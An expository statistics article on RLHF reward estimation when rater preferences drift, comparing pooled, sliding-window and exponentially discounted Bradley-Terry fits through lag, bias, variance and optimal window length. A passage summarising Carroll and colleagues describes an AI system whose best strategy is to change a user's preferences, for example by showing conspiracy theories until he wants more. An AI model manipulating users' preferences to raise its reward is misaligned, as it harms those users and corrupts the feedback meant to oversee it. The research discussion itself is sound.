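# Lag, bias and variance in pooled and recency-weighted reward estimates

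## Comparisons collected over time and three ways to weight them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A developer uses many such picks to fit a reward model, a function that scores each response, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Any error in the reward model therefore carries over into the language model.

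Comparisons are often collected over weeks or longer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes vendors delivering them in weekly batches over a typical six-week contract, and some applications ask users to choose between two answers during everyday use, with no end date. If raters' preferences changed during collection, the older comparisons are evidence about preferences they no longer hold. But discarding those comparisons leaves less data, and each comparison is so noisy that estimating a reward accurately takes many of them.

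### From choices to a reward gap

The standard statistical model of these choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), where θ = r(A) − r(B)

The difference θ is the reward gap, measured in logits because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Raters split evenly at a gap of 0, while 62% prefer A at a gap of 0.5, 73% at 1, and 95% at 3. Adding ten points to every reward leaves the gaps, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

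Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. For a single pair of responses, let x = 1 when a rater picks A and x = 0 when a rater picks B. The log-likelihood is the sum of x ln p + (1−x) ln(1−p) over all answers, and its slope with respect to θ is the sum of x − p. Setting that slope to zero makes p equal to the observed share of votes for A. If A wins 62 comparisons out of 100, the estimated gap is ln(62/38), or 0.49 logits. A real reward model shares parameters across millions of possible pairs and has no such closed form, but an optimiser maximises the same quantity.

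Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that an even split can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the raters missed a large difference that was hard to see. Xing also tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, for cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no set of rewards can reproduce. Cycles made up 4.2% of the signal, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The formula is therefore slightly wrong, though the best-fitting rewards lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Attention matters more here, because if raters grew tired over a long contract, the fitted gap would shrink towards zero with no change in what they value.

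### A gap with a date

The formula also works when the gap changes over time. If θ_t is the gap on date t, the probability of preferring A on that date is 1/(1 + exp(−θ_t)). *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to sports teams whose strength varies over a season. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, with a reward that depends on the prompt, the response and the time. But on any one date there may be only one comparison of a given pair, or none, so every usable estimate of θ_t has to include answers from other dates.

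Son and colleagues list three reasons why recorded preferences shift: new information comes out, the population of raters changes, or social influence changes people's minds. The AI system itself can be that influence. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 participants talked to an AI for about five minutes a day. Those whose conversations turned personal came to prefer AI over humans for personal matters more than they had before. Their preference changed within a month, though it concerned whom to talk to rather than which of two answers is better.

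But people can change their answers without changing their preferences. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time. Fixed preferences would also produce such departures. Someone with a constant 90% probability of choosing patient A would choose patient B about one time in ten. Decision models fitted to a participant's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

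There is also evidence that raters' standards can change while the reward gap stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The share of voters calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The voters had become stricter with both answers, and being equally strict with both doesn't change the difference between them. Developers therefore need to show drift, meaning a change in the true reward gap, in the data rather than assume it because raters' standards moved.

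### One fit, three weight patterns

Suppose the gap may have drifted and the developer wants its present value. Number the comparisons by age, so that k = 0 is the newest, k = 1 the one before it, and so on. Give each comparison a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose θ to maximise

Σ w_k [x_k ln p + (1−x_k) ln(1−p)]

The same calculation as before now sets p equal to the weighted share of votes for A. Three patterns of weights cover most of what people do in practice:

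- The pooled estimate gives all N comparisons the weight 1/N, whatever their date.
- A sliding window gives the latest W comparisons the weight 1/W and everything older zero.
- Exponential discounting makes the weight proportional to γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Russac, Cappé and Garivier (2020), in *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits*, write all three weightings as maximum-likelihood fits for a family of models that includes logistic regression. Son and colleagues apply the discounted version to the training loss of a language model. In a finite archive, the discounted weights need a scaling constant to sum to 1. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* (2024) gives this constant as (1−γ)/(1−γ^N).

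A toy archive of ten comparisons shows the patterns side by side, here with a window of four and a discount factor of 0.6.

| Age k | Rater's choice | Pooled | Window, W = 4 | Discounting, γ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (newest) | A | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
| 1 | A | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.241 |
| 2 | A | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.145 |
| 3 | B | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.087 |
| 4 | A | 0.100 | 0 | 0.052 |
| 5 | B | 0.100 | 0 | 0.031 |
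| 6 | B | 0.100 | 0 | 0.019 |
| 7 | A | 0.100 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 8 | B | 0.100 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 9 (oldest) | B | 0.100 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Weighted share for A | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Estimated gap (logits) | | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The same ten answers give a tie, a clear preference for A, or a strong one, depending on how they are weighted. The table could mean that raters increasingly preferred A and that the pooled estimate lags behind this change, but whether ten answers are enough to show this depends on how noisy they are.

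### Bias, variance and the noise of one comparison

Every estimate needs a target date, the date whose preferences it should describe. Usually this is the present. Bias is the expected estimate minus the true gap at the target date. Variance is the spread of the estimate that comes from the randomness of the answers: ask the same people again and some will choose differently. The estimate's total error is the sum of a fixed part (the bias) and a random part that averages to zero, so squaring the error and taking the average leaves no cross term:

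mean squared error = bias² + variance

The square root of the mean squared error is the typical error, in logits. For example, an estimate with a bias of −0.3 and a variance of 0.04 has a mean squared error of 0.13 and a typical error of 0.36.

Including old comparisons biases the estimate if the gap has drifted, while using few comparisons increases its variance. The standard error that statistical software reports normally covers only the variance, so it can be badly misleading. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, a 2023 paper on judging decision rules from logged data, found that even a short window can introduce enough bias to invalidate its confidence interval.

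The variance follows from the coin-flip nature of a single answer. An answer that comes out as A with probability p has variance p(1−p), so the share of A among N independent answers has variance p(1−p)/N. To get from the share to the gap, one applies ln(p/(1−p)), a curve whose slope is 1/(p(1−p)). A small error in the share turns into an error in the gap that is larger by that factor, and the variance grows by the factor squared:

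variance of the estimated gap ≈ [1/(p(1−p))]² · p(1−p)/N = 1/(N p(1−p))

One comparison therefore contributes a noise variance of σ² = 1/(p(1−p)). When two responses are nearly equal, p is close to one half and σ² is about 4. As the gap grows, σ² rises slowly at first, to 4.3 at a gap of 0.5 and 5.1 at a gap of 1, and then steeply, to 22 at a gap of 3. At that gap almost every rater gives the same answer, and most of the information comes from the rare dissents.

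Xing derives the same quantity, σ², from Fisher information, which measures how much information one answer gives about an unknown parameter. For the reward gap, it is p(1−p), which is at most 1/4, and σ² is its inverse. In Xing's model, limited attention multiplies the gap by a factor β before the rater chooses, and the information falls with β². When β is 1/2 and raters split evenly, σ² is 16 instead of 4, so the developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same precision. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) gives the Fisher information for a reward model with many parameters, where p(1−p) is multiplied by a term for how much the two responses differ in their features. Comparing near-identical responses therefore gives little information, even when raters split evenly.

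These formulas assume large samples and fail in very small ones. Four indifferent raters will all give the same answer one time in eight, and the maximum-likelihood gap is then infinite. Russac and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large parameter values. Xing adds half a vote to each side before taking the logarithm.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make the count of comparisons a poor guide to precision. If every comparison has noise variance σ², the weighted estimate has variance σ² Σ w_k². An equally weighted fit to n comparisons has variance σ²/n. Equating the two gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same variance:

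effective sample size = 1 / Σ w_k²

Pooling gives each of the N comparisons a weight of 1/N, so Σ w_k² = 1/N and the effective sample size, 1/Σ w_k², is N. For a window of W comparisons, the effective sample size is W. Discounting over a long archive gives weights of (1−γ)γ^k, whose squares sum to (1−γ)²/(1−γ²) = (1−γ)/(1+γ), so the effective sample size is (1+γ)/(1−γ). Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026) derive the same result in different notation in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*. Le Roux (2019) uses it in *Anytime Tail Averaging* to match a discount factor to a window of equal variance, which gives γ = (W−1)/(W+1). A discount factor of 0.99 has the same variance as a window of 199 comparisons, and 0.998 has the same variance as a window of 999.

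For the toy archive, the formula gives 10 for the pool, 4 for the window and 3.95 for discounting, the last after a small correction for the archive's finite length. With σ² at 4, the random error is roughly 0.6 logits for the pool and 1 logit for both the window and discounting. The estimates of 0, 1.10 and 1.75 are therefore compatible with raters who never changed their minds.

As the archive grows, the variance of the pooled estimate keeps falling, while a fixed window or discount factor keeps the effective sample size constant, however many more comparisons the developer buys. The calculation assumes that answers are independent. If ten raters supply ten comparisons each, and each rater's answers correlate at 0.1, the hundred comparisons carry about as much information as 53 independent ones.

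### The running example

In this example, a group of raters compares two styles of answer, A and B, and most of them prefer B at first. The true reward gap rises linearly from −0.5 logits on day 0 to +0.5 on day 100, so the share of raters who prefer A rises from 38% to 62%, reaching 50% on day 50. The developer collects n = 100 comparisons a day, for a total of 10,000. The drift is u = 0.01 logits per day, or v = 0.0001 logits per comparison, with u = nv. Over this range σ² stays between 4.0 and 4.3, so we treat it as 4 throughout.

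This drift is fast. The share preferring A rises by about seven percentage points a month, whereas Chen and colleagues measured a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, in the decisive votes of 2024. Even so, the drift can't be detected from one day to the next, because a single day's comparisons estimate the gap only to within about 0.2 logits, which is as much as it moves in twenty days. Pooling all 10,000 comparisons reduces the random error to 0.02 logits, but the gap moved from −0.5 to +0.5 while they were being collected. The target date is day 100, when the true gap is +0.5.

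## Which date an estimate describes

In the running example, the pooled estimate is about 0, which was the true gap on day 50 but is half a logit below the true gap on day 100. Every other weighting also produces an estimate that describes a particular date, which we can find with a short calculation.

### Mean age

Over a range of a logit or so the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight, so averaging raters' answers comes to much the same as averaging the gaps that produced them. Write θ_T for the present gap and θ_{T−k} for the gap k comparisons ago. Then

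expected estimate ≈ Σ w_k θ_{T−k}

Under steady drift, the gap k comparisons ago was θ_T − vk. Since the weights add up to 1,

expected estimate ≈ θ_T − v · Σ w_k k

The sum Σ w_k k is the mean age of the comparisons, and the right-hand side is the gap as it was exactly that long ago. So the lag equals the mean age, and the bias is minus the drift rate times the mean age. If raters change their minds twice as fast, the bias doubles, but the estimate still describes the same date.

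With equal weights, the mean age is midway between the newest and oldest ages. A pool of N comparisons has ages from 0 to N−1, so its mean age is (N−1)/2. Likewise, a window of W comparisons has a mean age of (W−1)/2. For discounting over a long archive, m denotes the mean age. The newest comparison has age 0 and weight 1−γ. The older comparisons have the remaining weight, γ, distributed in the same pattern but shifted back one step, so their mean age is m+1. Therefore m = γ(m+1), which gives m = γ/(1−γ).

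In the running example, with 100 comparisons a day:

| Weighting | Mean age (comparisons) | Lag (days) | Date described | Expected estimate | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, N = 10,000 | 4,999.5 | 50 | day 50 | 0.00 | 0.020 |
| Window, W = 2,000 | 999.5 | 10 | day 90 | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | 999 | 10 | day 90 | 0.40 | 0.045 |

The last two rows agree because the effective sample size is 2m+1 in both cases. A discount factor chosen with Le Roux's formula to match a window's variance therefore also matches its lag. A shorter window would bring the date closer to day 100 but add noise, and the best length balances lag against noise.

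Forecasting texts give slightly larger average ages. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) gives (W+1)/2 for a window and 1/(1−γ) for a discounted average, both one step larger because Nau counts from the period being forecast, which is one step after the newest observation. Son and colleagues also count this way, since their newest training data come from step T−1 and their target is the reward at step T. The extra step is negligible at 100 comparisons a day, where it is about a quarter of an hour, but with monthly batches it is a month.

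In the Python data library pandas, users can also set the discounting by its "center of mass", γ/(1−γ), which is the mean age counted from the newest observation. They can instead set a half-life, the age at which a weight has fallen by half. The half-life is easy to mistake for the lag, but the mean age is about 1.44 half-lives, so a half-life of 30 days produces a lag of about 43 days.

Nau shows the effect on a noisy series of 99 observations whose local average rises and falls. Moving averages over 3, 5, 9 and 19 observations trail its turning points by about 2, 3, 5 and 10 periods, as the formula predicts. With the longest window, the forecast errors also come in long runs of the same sign. A developer can look for such runs in preference data. If a reward model underrates one style of answer in each new batch, lag is a more likely cause than chance.

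### When the drift changes speed

Preferences don't have to move in a straight line. They may change quickly after some event and then settle, and in that case the mean age alone no longer fixes the date. Let c be the rate at which the drift itself changes. The gap at age a is then θ_T − va + ½ca². The average of a² is m² + s², where s² is the variance of the ages, so

expected estimate ≈ (gap one mean age ago) + ½cs²

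The general theory of local averages is based on the same kind of expansion. *Function Estimation Using Data Adaptive Kernel Estimation* (2018) uses it to show why the averaging width should be smaller where the underlying curve varies faster.

At the same mean age m, discounting spreads weight more widely across ages than a window does. The variance of age is (W²−1)/12 = m(m+1)/3 for a window of W observations and γ/(1−γ)² = m(m+1) for discounting, which is three times as much. Nau compares a nine-observation window with discounting at γ = 0.8, which has the same mean age. Discounting puts more weight on the three newest observations, less on the fourth to ninth, and some on everything older. Those older observations pull the estimate furthest off when the reward's path curves.

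How much this matters depends on the spread. Suppose the gap again goes from −0.5 to +0.5 in 100 days, but the rise slows steadily and stops on day 100. The gap on day 90 is 0.490. The 20-day window gives 0.487 and discounting with the same mean age gives 0.480, and both differences are much smaller than the random error of 0.045. The bend causes a larger error in the pool, which gives 0.16 although the gap on day 50 was 0.25. The pool therefore describes day 42. If the rise had started slowly and sped up, the pool would have described day 58.

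### Averaging answers instead of gaps

The model itself causes a larger departure. A weighted fit matches the weighted share of votes for A, so it averages probabilities and then converts the average into a gap. Averaging the gaps directly would give a different number whenever the curve relating gaps to probabilities bends between them.

Suppose half the comparisons date from a time when the gap was 0 and half from a time when it was 4. The average gap is 2. But raters chose A 50% of the time in the early half and 98.2% of the time in the late half, or 74.1% overall, so the estimated gap is ln(0.741/0.259) = 1.05. Raising the late gap from 4 to 8 would raise the estimate only to 1.10, because raters who already choose A almost every time can't choose it much more often.

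When the gaps differ less, the shortfall is approximately (p − ½) times their variance, where p is the probability at the average gap. For example, an equal mix of gaps of 1 and 2 gives an estimate of 1.42 instead of the average, 1.50. In the running example, the path is symmetric around zero, so the errors on the two sides cancel and the pooled estimate stays at 0.

The shortfall also shifts the date the pooled estimate describes, making the lag longer when a preference is growing than when it is fading. If the gap climbs steadily from 0 to 4 over 100 days, the pooled estimate is 1.59, which was the true gap on day 40, so the lag is 60 days instead of 50. If the gap falls steadily from 4 to 0, the estimate is again 1.59, but that was the true gap on day 60, so the lag is 40 days.

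*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper's examples include preferences that depend on the day of the week or the month when the model ignores the date. It proves that a standard Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking can be the reverse of the ranking by average reward. If the gap is −0.6 for 80 days and +4 for the next 20, the average gap is +0.32, which favours A, but raters choose A only 48% of the time, so the pooled estimate is −0.08, which favours B.

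Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, as long as the context stays hidden, any deterministic learning algorithm will in some cases fail to recover the ranking by average reward, even from unlimited comparisons. Storing the date with each comparison adds almost no overhead and means that time is no longer part of the hidden context.

One partial check for an archive without dates is to fit a range of possible rewards for each response, instead of a single value, and measure how much of the variation the visible inputs explain. In an experiment with one version of this method, the inputs explained 89% of the variation when raters had judged helpfulness, 77% when they had judged harmlessness, and 53% on the two datasets combined. Mixing old and new preferences might also lower the share explained, though the experiment mixed criteria and not dates.

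### Uneven data volume

Mean age in comparisons can be converted directly into days only if comparisons are collected at a constant rate, which is rare for successful products. Suppose daily volume grows exponentially at rate g, so that the number of comparisons collected a days ago is e^(−ga) times today's number. Pooling weights every comparison equally, so each day's total weight falls exponentially with its age. The pool is therefore discounted by date, although nobody chose this, and its mean age levels off at 1/g days.

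If volume doubles every 90 days, g is 0.0077 a day and the pool's mean age can't exceed 130 days. After 100 days of collection the mean age is 44 days, compared with 50 at constant volume. After a year it is 107 days instead of 183, and after two years 127 instead of 365. A developer who has always pooled may therefore have been favouring recent data without knowing it. The random error keeps shrinking as the archive grows, but a drift of 0.001 logits a day leaves a bias of 0.13 logits that further collection at the same growth rate won't reduce.

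Shrinking volume raises the pool's mean age. If a project starts with a large campaign and its volume then halves every 90 days, the pool's mean age after a year is 259 days. Calling that dataset "a year of feedback" would make it sound much more recent than it is.

The meaning of a discount factor depends on the same issue. A developer can discount per comparison, so that weight falls with the number of newer comparisons, or per day, so that it falls with elapsed time. Son and colleagues discount by time step and give all comparisons from one step the same weight. In pandas, the half-life is a number of observations unless the user supplies dates, in which case it can be a length of time. The two rules below are equivalent at 100 comparisons a day, but not once the volume settles at a different level.

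| Comparisons a day | Lag, per-comparison discounting | Random error | Lag, per-day discounting | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 0.045 | 10 days | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 days | 0.045 | 10 days | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 0.045 | 10 days | 0.014 |

Discounting per comparison keeps the noise constant and lets the lag vary, while discounting per day does the reverse. The same is true of sliding windows defined as the latest 2,000 comparisons or the latest 20 days, respectively. Per-day discounting seems the better default when preferences shift because of news or a changing population, since those shifts continue whether or not anyone is collecting data. Counting comparisons makes more sense if the work of comparing changes the raters.

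*Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (Movellan, 2015) gives the per-day rule for observations at irregular times. An observation of age a gets a weight proportional to e^(−a/τ), where τ is a fixed time scale. At constant volume, the mean age is about τ. Under the same formulas, all the weights shrink by the same factor during a pause in collection, so the estimate doesn't change, but its lag grows by one day per day. The first comparison after the pause then gets more weight than usual.

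Growth in volume lowers the mean age of the data below what the developer's chosen discount would give alone, because the growth rate adds to the discount rate. With τ at 130 days and volume doubling every 90 days, the mean age is 65 days instead of 130.

### Estimates of the present, the future and the past

So far the target has been the present. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, define three estimates that differ in how the target date relates to the data:

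- A filter estimates the value at date t from data up to and including t.
- A predictor estimates the value at date t from data that stop some steps earlier.
- A smoother estimates the value at date t from data on both sides of it, with weights that fall off exponentially in each direction.

Developers often compute a filter when they need a predictor. People will use a language model for months after its training data end, and that delay adds to the lag. In the running example, a window of 2,000 comparisons describes day 90. If the model is in use on day 130 and the drift has continued, the estimate is 40 days out of date and the true gap is 0.8, twice the estimated 0.4. Donker van Heel and Shephard's predictor can include a pull towards the long-run average that strengthens as the forecast reaches further ahead. Without that pull, it repeats the latest filtered value, and neither version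 extends a trend.

A smoother can estimate the gap on a past day much more accurately than a filter can. Suppose that on day 100 the developer wants to know the gap on day 50. A filter that stops on day 50, with γ = 0.999, has a lag of ten days and an expected estimate of −0.1. A smoother with the same discount factor also uses the comparisons after day 50, when the gap was as far above its day-50 value as it had been below it before. The errors from the earlier and later comparisons cancel, so the expected estimate is 0, the true value. The smoother also uses twice as much data, which reduces the random error from 0.045 to 0.032 logits.

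The cancellation is complete only when the drift is steady and both sides have enough data. If the path bends, the term ½cs² remains, because ages on both sides of the target contribute to the spread. Near the end of the archive, there are fewer newer comparisons to offset the older ones. With this smoother, the lag is about 1 day for a target 30 days before the end, 2.2 days at 20 days before, 4.5 days at 10 days before, and the full 10 days at the end. On the last day there are no newer comparisons, so the smoother's formula reduces to the filter's.

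Positive weights can remove the lag only if the newest comparison gets all the weight, because every available comparison has an age of zero or more. Otherwise, some old comparisons must get negative weight. This happens when a developer fits a straight line to the window and uses its value at the end. Under steady drift, this method removes the lag but quadruples the variance, so it may not make the estimate more accurate. In Nau's example, adding a trend to a discounted average left the typical forecast error almost unchanged, at 98.9 compared with 98.4 without it.

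Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, also uses two-sided weights for describing history and one-sided weights for real-time use. A chart of past preferences drawn with a smoother will therefore look more accurate than any estimate the developer could have had at the time.

### Choosing the target date

Lag is an error only relative to a target date. The pooled estimate is the most precise one in the example for someone who wants to know what raters thought on day 50. Most work on drifting preferences, including that of Son and colleagues, takes the present as the target, but the data can't show whether the present is the right target.

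In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy when the system itself may change them. They model a reward function that can change in response to the system's actions, and compare eight objectives. Some score each action by the person's preferences at that moment, some by the person's initial preferences, and some by their final ones.

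The argument for using the latest preferences is that they belong to the person who now has to live with the results. People learn, and their later judgements often take more into account. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model comes from a user's initial preferences. If that user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. In another example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he is one he hates it. A system that keeps serving the original ambition leaves him permanently unhappy. A long lag has some of the same effect, because the estimate still reflects preferences that people have since abandoned.

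There is more reason to use a person's earlier preferences when the system itself changed them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives a reward of -100 by his present standards, but it also makes him value the next one at +100. If a system adds up reward as Bob feels it at each moment, the total is positive from the third step, so its best strategy is to change his preferences. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because Bob will now sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. A shorter lag would only bring the altered preference into the reward model sooner.

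This is plausible, given the shift towards AI that Shi and colleagues measured. Their study doesn't establish whether that shift was manipulation or a reasonable response to experience, and a log of comparisons would look the same either way. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own model, in which the influence can seem welcome if a different story is attached to the same numbers.

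One compromise is to aim for the preferences people would have had without the system. A developer might approximate these with recency-weighted comparisons from people who haven't used it. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it also discards any improvement the system helped bring about, and Carroll and colleagues show that it can still reward unwanted influence. They find faults in all eight objectives, including their own most cautious one, which accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In some of their examples, that leaves doing nothing as the only option.

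If the developer chooses preferences from before the system's launch, the choice of estimate changes too. Suppose the system launched on day 50. The smoother would normally be the best estimate for that date, but half its weight would fall on comparisons made after launch, by people the system may already have influenced. A filter that stops on day 50 avoids those comparisons, but its ten-day lag makes the estimate −0.1 instead of 0.

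## Steady drift and the best window length

In the running example, the latest 2,000 comparisons give an estimate of the gap as of day 90, with a random error of 0.045 logits. Halving the window would move the estimate to day 95 but raise the random error to 0.063 logits. Whether this reduces the total error depends on how fast the gap is changing. If the gap changes at a constant rate, we can calculate the window length that minimizes the total error.

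### Balancing lag against noise

A window of W comparisons has a mean age of about W/2. With a drift of v logits per comparison, its bias is therefore −vW/2, and its variance is σ²/W. Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives

mean squared error = v²W²/4 + σ²/W

Lengthening the window raises the squared bias and lowers the variance. The total is smallest where one more comparison adds as much squared bias as it removes variance. The squared bias rises at a rate of v²W/2 and the variance falls at a rate of σ²/W². Setting the two rates equal gives W³ = 2σ²/v², so the best length is

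W* = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3)

Substituting W* into the formula gives a squared bias of σ²/(2W*), which is half the variance and so a third of the mean squared error. The estimate still lags noticeably at this window length, with a bias 0.71 times its standard deviation. Shortening the window until the lag is negligible makes the estimate worse, because it adds more variance than it removes in squared bias. The root-mean-square error at W* is about 1.09 (σ²v)^(1/3).

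A window and a discounted fit with equal effective sample sizes also have equal lags, so they have the same mean squared error under steady drift. The best discount factor is therefore (W*−1)/(W*+1).

Researchers in other fields have derived the discounted version directly. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026), a paper on an algorithm for training neural networks, derives it for a discounted average of a signal that moves in a straight line. In the notation used here, the best discount factor satisfies v²γ(1+γ)² = σ²(1−γ)³. When γ is close to 1, this simplifies to 1−γ = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). Singh (2026), in *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge*, obtains the same cube root for a regression whose true coefficients drift at a constant rate. Singh's regression also pulls its estimates towards earlier ones, but the two formulas agree if that pull is removed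 and there is only one coefficient.

### The running example solved

With v = 0.0001 and σ² = 4, the ratio 2σ²/v² is 800 million, and its cube root is 928. The best window is therefore the latest 928 comparisons, or 9.3 days of data. The equivalent discount factor is 0.998, which halves a comparison's weight every 3.2 days. Either way the lag is 4.6 days, so on day 100 the expected estimate is 0.454 instead of 0.5.

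| Window | Comparisons | Bias | Random error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day only | 100 | −0.005 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Half the best length | 464 | −0.023 | 0.093 | 0.096 |
| Best length | 928 | −0.046 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Twice the best length | 1,857 | −0.093 | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Whole archive (pooled) | 10,000 | −0.500 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

A typical error of 0.080 logits is about two percentage points in the share of raters who prefer A. The pooled estimate puts that share at 50% when it is really 62%. Its random error is less than a third of the best window's, but its typical error is six times as large. Even an estimate from the last day alone, which uses 1% of the data, is much more accurate than the pooled estimate.

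### What a wrong length costs

A developer rarely knows the drift rate well enough to calculate W* exactly. If the chosen window is c times the best length, its mean squared error is

c²/3 + 2/(3c)

times the minimum. Doubling the best length raises the mean squared error by 67%, and halving it raises it by 42%. Because the typical error is a square root, it rises by only 29% and 19%. Near the minimum the curve is flatter still, and a window 25% too long adds about 5% to the mean squared error.

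An error in the assumed drift rate matters even less, since W* varies only as the −2/3 power of the drift rate. Assuming twice the true rate makes the window 37% too short and raises the typical error by 9%, while assuming half the true rate makes the window 59% too long and raises the typical error by 12%. A rough guess is usually good enough if it has the right order of magnitude.

For large mistakes, however, the direction matters greatly. A window ten times too short has 6.7 times the minimum mean squared error, while one ten times too long has 33 times the minimum. Lengthening the window raises squared bias in proportion to c², whereas shortening it raises variance only in proportion to 1/c. Singh considers forgetting too fast the less harmful error, and the rule Singh uses to set the forgetting rate during operation tends to err in that direction.

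In Nau's series of 99 observations, forecast error also changes little near the best window length, though the series' average rises and falls instead of drifting steadily. The typical forecast error is 101.6 with a moving average of five observations and about 104 with either three or nine. It rises to 118 with nineteen, and to 122 when each forecast repeats the latest observation. These figures include the noise in the observation being forecast, which no choice of window can reduce, so they understate how much a poor window worsens the estimate of the average.

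A long window also makes the reported uncertainty less reliable, because a standard confidence interval ignores lag. Under steady drift, a 95% interval would contain the true gap 89% of the time at the best window length, 94% at half that length, and only 48% at twice that length. This gives developers who need a reliable interval as well as a good estimate another reason to prefer a window that is slightly too short.

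### More data and slower drift

The formula for W* counts comparisons, but preferences usually drift by the calendar. With n comparisons a day and a drift of u logits a day, v is u/n, and the best length in days is

W*/n = (2σ²/(n u²))^(1/3)

If the developer collects eight times as many comparisons a day, the best window covers half as many days but holds four times as many comparisons. The extra data therefore lets the developer average more answers and use more recent ones. If the data volume stays the same and the drift becomes ten times slower, the best window is 4.6 times longer.

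| Drift (logits a day) | Comparisons a day | Best window (comparisons) | Best window (days) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 0.173 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 928 | 9.3 | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 3,713 | 4.6 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4,309 | 43 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 0.017 |

Improving accuracy takes more data under drift than with fixed preferences. With fixed preferences, halving the error of a pooled estimate takes four times the data, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data. With steady drift and the best window length, the same reductions take eight times and a thousand times the data.

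When the developer collects the data also matters. In the running example, about nine tenths of the 10,000 comparisons fall outside the best window. If the developer had instead collected all 10,000 in the last ten days, at 1,000 a day, the best window would hold 4,309 of them and the typical error would be 0.037 instead of 0.080. For an estimate of present preferences, collecting the data in a short period just before training is a better use of the same budget than collecting it steadily over a long one, as long as enough raters are available.

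The best window is longer when answers are noisier. If half-attentive raters raise σ² from 4 to 16, as in Xing's model, the best window grows from 9.3 to 15 days and the typical error rises from 0.080 to 0.128. Correlation between answers also lengthens the best window, by 24% if each rater makes ten comparisons in quick succession, with answers correlated at 0.1. A developer who assumes independence will choose a window that is a little too short, but this increases the error only slightly.

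### When to pool

The mean squared error keeps falling as the window grows towards W*. If the whole archive is shorter than W*, pooling all of it gives the lowest error, even though the preferences are drifting. In the running example, the archive is shorter than W* for the first nine days. On day 5 it holds 500 comparisons, and the pooled estimate has a bias of only −0.025, compared with a random error of 0.089.

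The condition has a more practical form. An archive of N comparisons is shorter than W* when N³ < 2σ²/v², which is the same as

vN < 1.41 · σ/√N

The left side is the total change in the gap during data collection, and σ/√N is the pooled estimate's random error. Pooling is therefore best when the total change is less than about 1.4 times that random error. For 10,000 comparisons, this limit is 0.028 logits, or 0.7 percentage points of vote share, whereas the gap in the example changes by 1 logit.

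Statistical tests can't detect a change as small as 0.028 logits in this archive. A straight line fitted to all 10,000 comparisons estimates the total change with a standard error of 0.069. At a change of 0.14 logits, or two standard errors, the best window is already only about a third of the archive, and its typical error is 0.042, compared with 0.072 for the pool. A test that finds no significant trend is therefore weak support for pooling. Still, the extra error is modest at that point, and the developer may reasonably accept it to avoid tuning a window.

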